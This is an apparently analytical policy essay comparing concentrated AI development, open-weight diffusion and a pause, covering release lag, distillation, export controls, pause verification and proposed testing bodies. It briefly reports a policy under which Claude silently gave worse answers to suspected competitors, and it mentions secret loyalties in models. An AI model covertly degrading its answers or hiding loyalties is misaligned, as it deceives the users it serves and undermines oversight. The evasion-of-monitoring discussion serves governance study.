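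Supporters of a pause can argue that it need not be a private arrangement among the leading firms. After the employees' statement in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Equal rules would stop one firm from overtaking another that had slowed down. They would not by themselves reduce the existing inequality in the market, which is why the AI Futures Project combines delay with a separate effort to spread power.

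### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The subscribers want to represent paying customers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

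Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because firms acting together can harm customers in ways that one firm facing competition cannot. If one company improves its product more slowly, customers can switch to a rival, unless all the rivals slow down too. The subscribers argue that the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable.

Critics of the firms' coordination say it happened mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. They see the July employee statement as an earlier sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They would therefore accept the later delays at Anthropic and OpenAI if each company decided independently.

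The suit shows a weakness in voluntary pacing. A firm that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, but if the firms agree to slow down together, a few companies decide for everyone how fast AI develops. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also thinks AI could kill everyone, and he objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements".

Amodei had anticipated part of the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition.

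A pause required by law would avoid most of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. But it would give whoever enforces the rule the power to set the pace.

### The power to enforce a pause

An enforcement agency would need to know who has large numbers of advanced chips and how they are used. It would have to inspect data centres, examine unreleased models and stop training runs in progress. The regulator that Sanders and Casar propose would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

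These powers are much greater than those Commerce used in June, when it only restricted who could use two finished models. An agency with vague rules could halt one company's work while letting a politically favoured rival continue. If it also kept the most dangerous models for its own tests, its staff might have the exclusive access that Forethought fears in a private firm. A military exemption would be worse, because it would let the armed forces develop stronger AI while everyone else had to stop.

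Lawmakers could reduce these dangers by separating the power to inspect a model from the power to run it. They could also require agencies to publish reasons for each order, allow quick appeals to a court, and apply the same limits to government projects. Rozenshtein asks for something similar in existing policy: he wants Congress to set proper standards and a defined process. These protections would slow action somewhat, which matters if an agency has only hours to stop a dangerous system. The agency could issue a short emergency order that expires unless a court extends it.

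### Who could stop a harmful decision?

The people who control the strongest AI system could use it to spy on political opponents, or build a secret loyalty into its successor. The table shows who could stop them under each option.

| Option | Who holds the strongest system | Who could stop them | When this would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated development | A few firms | Employees, outside evaluators, governments and courts | AI replaces the employees, or the government wants the same thing |
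| Open diffusion | Usually the same firms, unless they publish their best models | The same people for a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one | The firms' lead grows, or a government runs its own copy |
| Pause | The same firms, with their existing models | The same people and an enforcement agency | The agency is corrupt, or exempts the armed forces |

Under concentrated development, a government can act on a problem only if it finds out about it. The government learned of the alleged weakness in Fable from a business partner, after the model was on sale. A secret loyalty in a model that never left the company would be much harder to notice, so employees and outside evaluators would matter more. If the government itself ordered surveillance, the firm could refuse, as Anthropic did, but it would risk its contracts and perhaps its ability to release models.

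Open diffusion would give political opponents AI tools to look for surveillance and defend themselves, but those tools would not let them switch off the system used against them. If that system were an open-weight model, its developer could not switch it off either.

A pause is most likely to stop the firms if inspectors already work inside them and can examine unreleased models. It would also keep AI systems weaker than they would otherwise become, so anyone planning to seize power would still need many people to cooperate. This advantage holds only if courts and legislators can overrule the agency enforcing the pause, and if the armed forces have to stop too.

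## Whether each option can be kept in place

An arrangement that works well for six months and then collapses may do less good than a weaker one that lasts. Concentrated development stops working once outsiders have models as capable as the leading firms' own. A pause stops working if someone can train a forbidden model in secret. Open diffusion depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train.

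### Measuring the release lag

The *release lag* is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. It is roughly how long the leading firms can keep a new capability behind their safeguards, unless someone steals the model sooner.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag at release runs from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on the same index to the day the open model's weights came out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. After release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It had reached 93 days by 3 December, so the same two models can support a claim of a two-month or a three-month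 lag. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An average over several months is less sensitive to the choice of day than a single measurement. In September Mozilla cited that figure alongside its own estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

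Mozilla also estimated that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months. That projection is fragile because part of the open developers' speed may come from copying what closed models can already do, which does not help them take the lead.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag.

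### Kimi K3 and the trend since

Until July 2026, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In April, the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one broad ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap, previously estimated at six to nine months, was now perhaps three to five. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

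Mozilla reported that K3 ranked first for building website interfaces but trailed Fable 5 by 92 points on professional work graded by experts. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons on such work.

The evidence that the gap is now widening is mixed. Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a slight widening. But K3 and K3.1 Pro came out after that, and both were less than four months behind on release.

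The lag between open-weight models and the frontier may be changing differently for hacking ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that this lag had fallen to between four and seven months, from six to ten in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the long end of that range. The two studies used different tests, and the American testing centre had put the same model only about four months behind, so these figures don't establish a trend.

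All these measurements compare public models. On 4 December Anthropic published results for three models it had finished in August, September and November but had not released. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The leading firms' advantage is therefore larger than the release lag suggests, and it will grow if they hold back more of their models.

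### What a lag of L months gives defenders

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can act before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. Only part of that time is usable. Suppose the lag is *L*, a software maker waits *a* for access to the closed model, and it then needs *r* to find and repair the flaws in its product. Its customers have this long to install the repairs:

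*L* − *a* − *r*

The table combines real dates with an imaginary software maker. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's hacking tests, and Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ended on 28 August. The software maker waits 30 days for access and needs 45 days for repairs.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
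| 0 | 7 April | Selected defenders get Mythos Preview |
| 30 | 7 May | The software maker gets access |
| 75 | 21 June | Its repairs are ready |
| 143 | 28 August | Z.ai's delay ends |

Customers have 68 days to install the update before attackers can download the open model. If half of those still exposed install it every 30 days, about 21% will remain exposed at the end of that time. With a lag of six and a half months, the middle of Barry's estimate, about 6% would still be exposed. With a lag of 64 days, like that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers would have the model 11 days before the repairs were ready.

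A software maker that never gets early access gains nothing from the lag, however long it is. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How capabilities leave the leading firms

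Distillation lets a developer copy some of a closed model's ability without its weights. The developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs only an account, or many accounts if the model's owner is watching for heavy users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to do this. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying.

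Kimi K3 is a difficult case for that conclusion, even though the White House accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's outputs. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but they can hardly explain the whole model. Moonshot might also have used older American models. Lambert instead credited the company with skilful work on data, algorithms and training environments. If he is right, ending distillation completely would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

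Theft of the weights would eliminate the lag. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could carry in a little over two hours. If the machines holding the weights could send only one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months. A limit like this gives the firm time to notice an outsider, but does less against an employee who can change the limit or carry away a disk.

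Ideas are even harder to contain. Researchers publish some of them and take others to their next job. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where the leading American firms are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Firms can publish less and tell fewer employees about each discovery, but employees who leave still remember what they learned.

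Even a firm's results can help its rivals by showing what is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining loss, which 机器之心 notes had been among the leading laboratories' most closely guarded secrets. The two firms published the figures to help each other agree on limits, but the openness that makes pacing easier also gives competitors information.

### Holding back chips and outputs

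Export controls can limit who builds advanced AI even when the methods are widely known. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer that knows how to train a better model may still lack the chips to do it. For years, though, Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it completely loses access to such computing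 power. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate the rule's effect.

Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a developer's models are always three months behind the frontier when they come out. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. If it releases one a year, its lag averages nine months. Other open developers could fill the gaps, but only if they still had enough chips.

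Export controls have no effect on models that people have already downloaded, and little effect on chips already in China. Chinese companies can also still buy Chinese chips, and the controls may encourage them to do so. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

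Distillation is harder to restrict, because a customer who can read an answer can also save it. A firm can verify its customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns of questions and refuse some of them, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. The House committees also want companies to share information about threats and the government to penalize developers that copy American models illicitly. The administration has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of this, as Axios reported in July. Sanctions might deter further copying, but they cannot recall a model whose weights are already public.

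A firm could most reliably stop competitors from distilling its best model by selling no access to it, but it would then lose the income that pays for the next one.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Kimi K3 also led some American officials to consider restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models. Most of the industry, including Anthropic, opposed this. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

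On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese AI models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models in the same way.

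IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb relies on Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months.

The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They did not propose a general ban.

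The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model works without its developer, while network equipment needs its maker's updates and spare parts. The committees also accepted that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They were more convincing when they warned that a model may have hidden behaviour that ordinary tests might miss, and that companies that build their products around free upgrades may later have to pay for them.

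A general ban on Chinese open models would be hard to enforce. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so there would be no payments to trace, and anyone can adapt a model and rename it. Large companies would probably comply anyway, but Amodei argued that criminals would not. Businesses that complied would lose some performance, since the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one by Raschka's measure.

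### Checking that a pause holds

Under an international pause, each country would need to know that the others were complying and to detect any cheating early enough to respond. Barnett and Scher, who want governments to be able to halt frontier development, listed about 400 research questions in 2025, including which computing power governments would need to monitor during a halt and how to monitor it. They thus treated the practical basis for the policy they favoured as unfinished.

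Most plans start from the fact that training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical speed, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The chips, servers and cooling might together draw 45 megawatts, which is difficult to hide.

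Verification would then have four parts:

1. *Locating chips.* Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could register each new one when it is sold and require its owner to report where it goes. Chips sold before the agreement are more difficult, because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they went from sales records, electricity use and intelligence.
2. *Monitoring large training runs.* Data centres would declare what their chips were doing, and monitors would check the declarations against power use, network traffic and computer logs. In the first stage of training, thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly, which looks different from answering customers' questions. Later training is easier to disguise, because much of it consists of a model producing answers for a grading program to score.
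3. *Inspection.* Inspectors would visit sites, compare the chips with the register and test the models they found. If they visited a random 10% of declared sites each month, the chance of catching a three-month secret run at one of them would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Over a year, it would be 72%. Visits to declared sites would never find a cluster that nobody had declared.
4. *Penalties.* A government could fine or close a company. Countries could cut off one another's chip supplies, impose sanctions or, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, threaten sabotage. If a cheat has a 27% chance of being caught, the penalty must be almost four times as large as the expected gain to make cheating unattractive.

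If a country could gain lasting military dominance by breaking the agreement, no penalty may be large enough to deter it. The agreement would then depend more on finding secret projects before they succeed than on punishing them. Inspectors would also need to protect ordinary commercial and military secrets, or countries would refuse to let them in.

### A limit that loosens every year

The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A limit of 10^26 training operations may block a dangerous model today but allow an equally dangerous one next year.

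Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, reported on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a frontier model can already fall below a threshold meant for frontier models.

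Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models and tests on a single scale and used it to estimate how fast algorithms improve. Their figure was about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations now, then after *t* years at that rate it will need:

10^26 / 6^*t*

The requirement halves about every four and a half months. The table shows it as the number of H100 chips needed for a 90-day run, under the same assumptions as before.

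| Years of progress | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

If inspectors could reliably find clusters of 1,000 or more chips but nothing smaller, they could prevent secret development of this capability for just under two years. Keeping it out of reach for longer would mean dividing the legal limit by six every year and looking for ever smaller clusters, until the rules covered universities and ordinary businesses.

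Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some supporters of a pause. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One proposal, known as Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to use them. A reader replied that secret projects now looked easier than assumed in the plan, so a pause could not last as long.

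Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, was less pessimistic. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models but perhaps not the strongest. The most dangerous capabilities may also need more computing than those models did. If a capability needed 10^27 operations, the inspectors in the example would have a little over three years instead of two.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Estimates depend on which models researchers compare, and an inefficient early model makes later progress look faster. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, matching a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would still require about 1,200 chips after three years. A pause might also slow the rate, since researchers test new algorithms by training models, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a pause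 that stopped only large training runs would still allow many small experiments, and AI systems could run many of them.

Governments could instead limit capability directly, for example with the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, because it applies to the finished model regardless of how much computing went into it. But pretraining loss doesn't capture some gains in ability, and inspectors can measure it only after they find the model. A capability limit would suit companies that cooperate with inspectors, but to find those that don't, inspectors would still have to find their chips.

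### What happens when a pause ends

The jump that Bostrom fears after a pause might be large. If training became six times as efficient each year, the same chips would provide 36 times as much effective computing power after a two-year pause. If the world's stock of chips also tripled each year, then as soon as the pause ended developers could train a model with 324 times the effective computing power of the last one before it, without anyone having studied any models in between.

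Governments could reduce the jump by restricting chip production and algorithm research as well as training. Both restrictions would be unpopular, and restricting research would require much closer surveillance of scientists. Ending the pause in stages would be less intrusive. If each stage allowed a sixfold increase in effective computing power and required new tests before the next, developers would need four stages to use up the backlog.

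The length of the pause matters less if safety research keeps pace, but a ban on building advanced AI might prevent that. After two years of productive safety research, developers might handle a large jump in AI capability better than they would have handled a small one at the start.

A pause could also intensify the race that follows it. A cap on capability would let weaker developers catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, leading teams are less careful when the gap is smaller. Lifting the cap when many developers are about equally capable could therefore be more dangerous than the original race, unless some rules on speed remained.

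### What Washington and Beijing have said

A lasting pause would need both the United States and China to take part, and their leaders have discussed AI but have not come close to agreeing to one. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

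Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

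None of these commitments would limit training. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also very hard to check, because an inspector examining a weapon cannot easily tell how much attention its operator will pay. The incident channel is more useful, since a pause would need a way to report and discuss suspected violations. But on 19 November Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

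American controls on chip exports complicate talks with China about pausing advanced AI. The controls help the United States stay ahead and would make a pause easier to enforce against China. They also give China reason to suspect that a pause is meant to preserve the American lead. And they encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose products American officials could not track. China might accept inspections more readily in exchange for chips, but supplying the chips would weaken the controls.

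### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

Existing open models will last whatever happens, but a policy of continuing to release new ones openly is less secure. Someone has to pay for each new model, and most people who download it pay the developer nothing.

Many of the leading open developers are not yet covering their costs. The House committees reported that Chinese developers were making heavy losses while receiving help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. In August, DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla recorded as the first rise in an open developer's list prices. The weights are still available for download, but they are no longer free for every business, because newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

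A company's reasons for publishing its models can disappear as it succeeds. An open release wins users and attention for a developer that is behind, but a developer with one of the best models can charge for access to it. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when it was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. Its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only through Meta's service, according to Epoch's data. Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing other Qwen models. However, Amazon released Ergo openly, and companies that sell chips or cloud computing can still profit from models they give away.

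One capable developer is enough to keep open models near the frontier. If five developers each had an independent 50% chance of giving up open releases, the chance that at least one would continue would be 97%. But their decisions are not independent, because Chinese companies build most of the leading open models and the Chinese government could stop many of those releases at once.

For now Beijing supports open release. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. The export controls China proposed in October would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.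 It would have a stronger motive to restrict access if Chinese models took the lead, or if someone used one to attack China.

A disaster could change policy elsewhere too. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, they used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees' chairmen called this an early warning, but they recommended limits on government contractors and infrastructure rather than an end to open releases. A much more destructive attack might well lead the United States to ban new releases. Developers abroad could still publish models, and Americans could still download them illegally, so the ban would work only if the few countries with capable developers adopted it together.

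## Proposals that combine the options

Some people think the world does not have to pick just one of the three options. Asawa and Gonzalez call the usual argument a "false dichotomy" between a few powerful laboratories and open models without safety oversight, and say people overlook a third path. They do not discuss a pause, though.

A government can apply different rules to different models. It could let anyone publish weak models, leave stronger ones to a few supervised firms and forbid anything stronger still. But for each model, someone must still choose whether to prevent its training, keep its weights private or make them public. A combined policy therefore needs someone to decide which models, users or dates each rule covers. Whoever decides which models are safe enough to publish holds some of the power that advocates of open release want to disperse.

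### Releasing models by tested risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Brussels think tank CFG proposes that each model should be only as open as its test results justify. Government safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology to decide which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. Developers could publish the weights of most models. If a model exceeded a threshold on these tests but had clear scientific value, only researchers with proven credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Others could use it in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment where they can experiment without downloading the weights. Most of the world would have no access to models too dangerous for any of these tiers, if there were any.

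CFG wants shared thresholds because developers now decide entirely on their own whether to release a model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that those benchmarks did not measure the danger that worried Anthropic. The example is good evidence that companies follow different rules, but not that R1 was dangerous.

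Tiered release would help prevent catastrophe and still give people early access to most models. It would disperse power only through models below the thresholds, and new models will keep crossing them. If the thresholds stay fixed, the policy gradually turns into concentrated development, with open release for older and weaker models.

Supporters can reply that regulators could raise the thresholds as society's defences improve, or as developers find safeguards that still work after a model is published. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. *Beyond the Binary* lists several lines of research, including encrypting parts of a model so that only approved users can modify it, but describes them all as early-stage.

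Experts may also disagree about where the thresholds belong. The US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, both studied whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert ability. Both thought an attacker would still need considerable expertise, but a regulator who read only one of the reports might set a very different limit depending on which one it was.

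### One testing body for open and closed models

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test all frontier models, open and closed. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. His plan would work in stages:

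1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and decides how high a model must score to count as "Frontier-class". Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, every frontier model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States, whichever country it comes from.
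4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not prepare their models for them. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that most of the board should be independent, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers. He also warned that within 18 months, open models could have the hacking abilities of that summer's frontier models, and far more dangerous abilities in biology. The prediction about hacking came true one month later, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

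Hassabis tries to meet all three goals. Testing should prevent catastrophes, a 30-day review delays the benefits very little, and the exemption protects small competitors. But the result depends heavily on what counts as passing the tests, since users can remove an open model's safeguards.

The sensible rule is to test each model in the condition in which users will have it. Testers who keep safeguards on for every model may approve an open model that becomes dangerous as soon as its developer publishes it, while testers who always turn them off may reject a closed model that customers could use safely. Under this rule, the plan would probably bar most very capable open models, as Amodei's tests might, and lead back to concentrated development. Control over the American market also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights on the internet, although it could keep law-abiding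 American companies from using them.

Two former government AI officials and a colleague raise other problems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their investments, and many of the ratings were far too generous. An AI testing body funded by the laboratories might have the same conflict of interest. It would also learn military secrets about every leading model, which would make it a target for spies, and allies might not trust an American body that industry pays for. The three propose splitting the work so that only neutral funders pay for writing the standards, while industry money goes to shared testing equipment.

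So far the plan has moved away from these safeguards. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the companies have not said how it would enforce them.

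Without outside enforcement, this is concentrated development with shared rules. It might still be useful preparation, because a government could later adopt the body's tests and hire its staff. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further and called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

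### Sharing models with approved people

Developers can also keep a model's weights private while giving outsiders more access than ordinary customers have. Asawa and Gonzalez want trusted researchers to have secure *white-box* access, which would let them examine a model's internal workings. Like Seger and colleagues, they do not want the laboratories to choose these researchers. They also want independent rules on what researchers may study and when their access can end.

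Vetted access helps safety research and adds little risk of misuse. It does much less to disperse power, because a researcher who can study a model cannot build a business on it or keep using it if the developer objects.

A more ambitious idea, called *regulated source*, would let approved organisations share models, code and technical knowledge with one another under common standards. The approving body might include governments, professional associations and civil society groups, and it could set different rules for different uses, including how much profit members may make. Supporters point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to check that they aren't making weapons.

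Regulated source would spread power among many organisations, as long as the approving body did not favour a few. However, the nuclear comparison fails at an important point, because a member that leaks a model's weights still has them and may leave no trace. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, and a country that gives some away has less of it.

Suppose each member of a regulated source arrangement has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 9.6% with ten members and 63% with a hundred, and a single leak would turn the arrangement into open diffusion. Members could instead use the model in a sandbox, which would prevent most leaks but disperse less power, because whoever ran the sandbox could cut them off.

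### Public research institutions

Governments could also pay for expertise outside the companies. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that regulation will fail if nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the firms that make them. They want new non-profit institutions to do frontier research, train researchers and policymakers, and advise governments. They point out that even when nuclear weapon designs were secret, enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge government policy.

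Konwinski proposes a similar "research commons", funded by governments, philanthropists and companies and with its own computing power. He objects to private control and gives an example from June, when Anthropic faced criticism for a policy that let Claude silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski still objects that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

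Such an institution would spread knowledge, which supports all three goals to some extent. But it would still have to decide whether to train frontier models. If it did, it would join the race and have to choose between publishing the weights and keeping them private. If it did not, its staff would depend on the companies for access to such models.

A commons would also have less money than the largest laboratories, as Konwinski concedes. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards methods that richer laboratories overlook. Suppose the institution had a sixth of a leading firm's computing power and equally good methods. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it could train an equally capable model about a year after the firm. With a one-year lag, it could still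 study most problems in detail, but it would probably be too far behind to limit the firm's power if AI starts to improve itself.

Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that earlier non-profits such as OpenAI turned to private investors because they needed money, but argue that permanent public and philanthropic funding would prevent this from happening again. That may be true, but the institution would then depend on politicians, who could threaten to cut its budget if it criticised a government project.

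### Halting only the frontier

A pause could apply to new frontier models and leave existing open ones alone. danielms (2026) argues for this in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post of 24 November, and discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. danielms thinks the main danger is that AI will improve itself until nobody can contain it, and that current open models cannot do this. They are not intelligent enough and cannot work independently for long enough, and the people who download them lack the computing power. So danielms wants governments to stop frontier development, and considers a ban on open-weight models unnecessary and perhaps counterproductive.

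This would protect people against loss of control. They would keep the benefits of existing models and the independence that comes with owning a copy, but would have to wait for the benefits of better models. Companies that rely on open models would also have less reason to oppose the proposal.

However, it does little about misuse. GLM-5.3, which can build attacks on common software, would remain legal. danielms could reply that a society can recover from many cyberattacks but not from losing control of a superintelligence, so it makes sense to stop the larger danger first. This reply is reasonable for hacking but would be much weaker for an open model that could help someone start a pandemic.

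Governments would also have to choose where to set the limit. If they set it at today's frontier, open developers could legally catch up within months. Anyone could then download a model as capable as today's best, and the pause would have become open diffusion up to that limit. A lower limit, at the level of today's open models, would prevent this, but governments would then have to decide what to do about the more capable models that firms already sell and the unreleased ones inside the firms, which danielms thinks are far ahead of open models.

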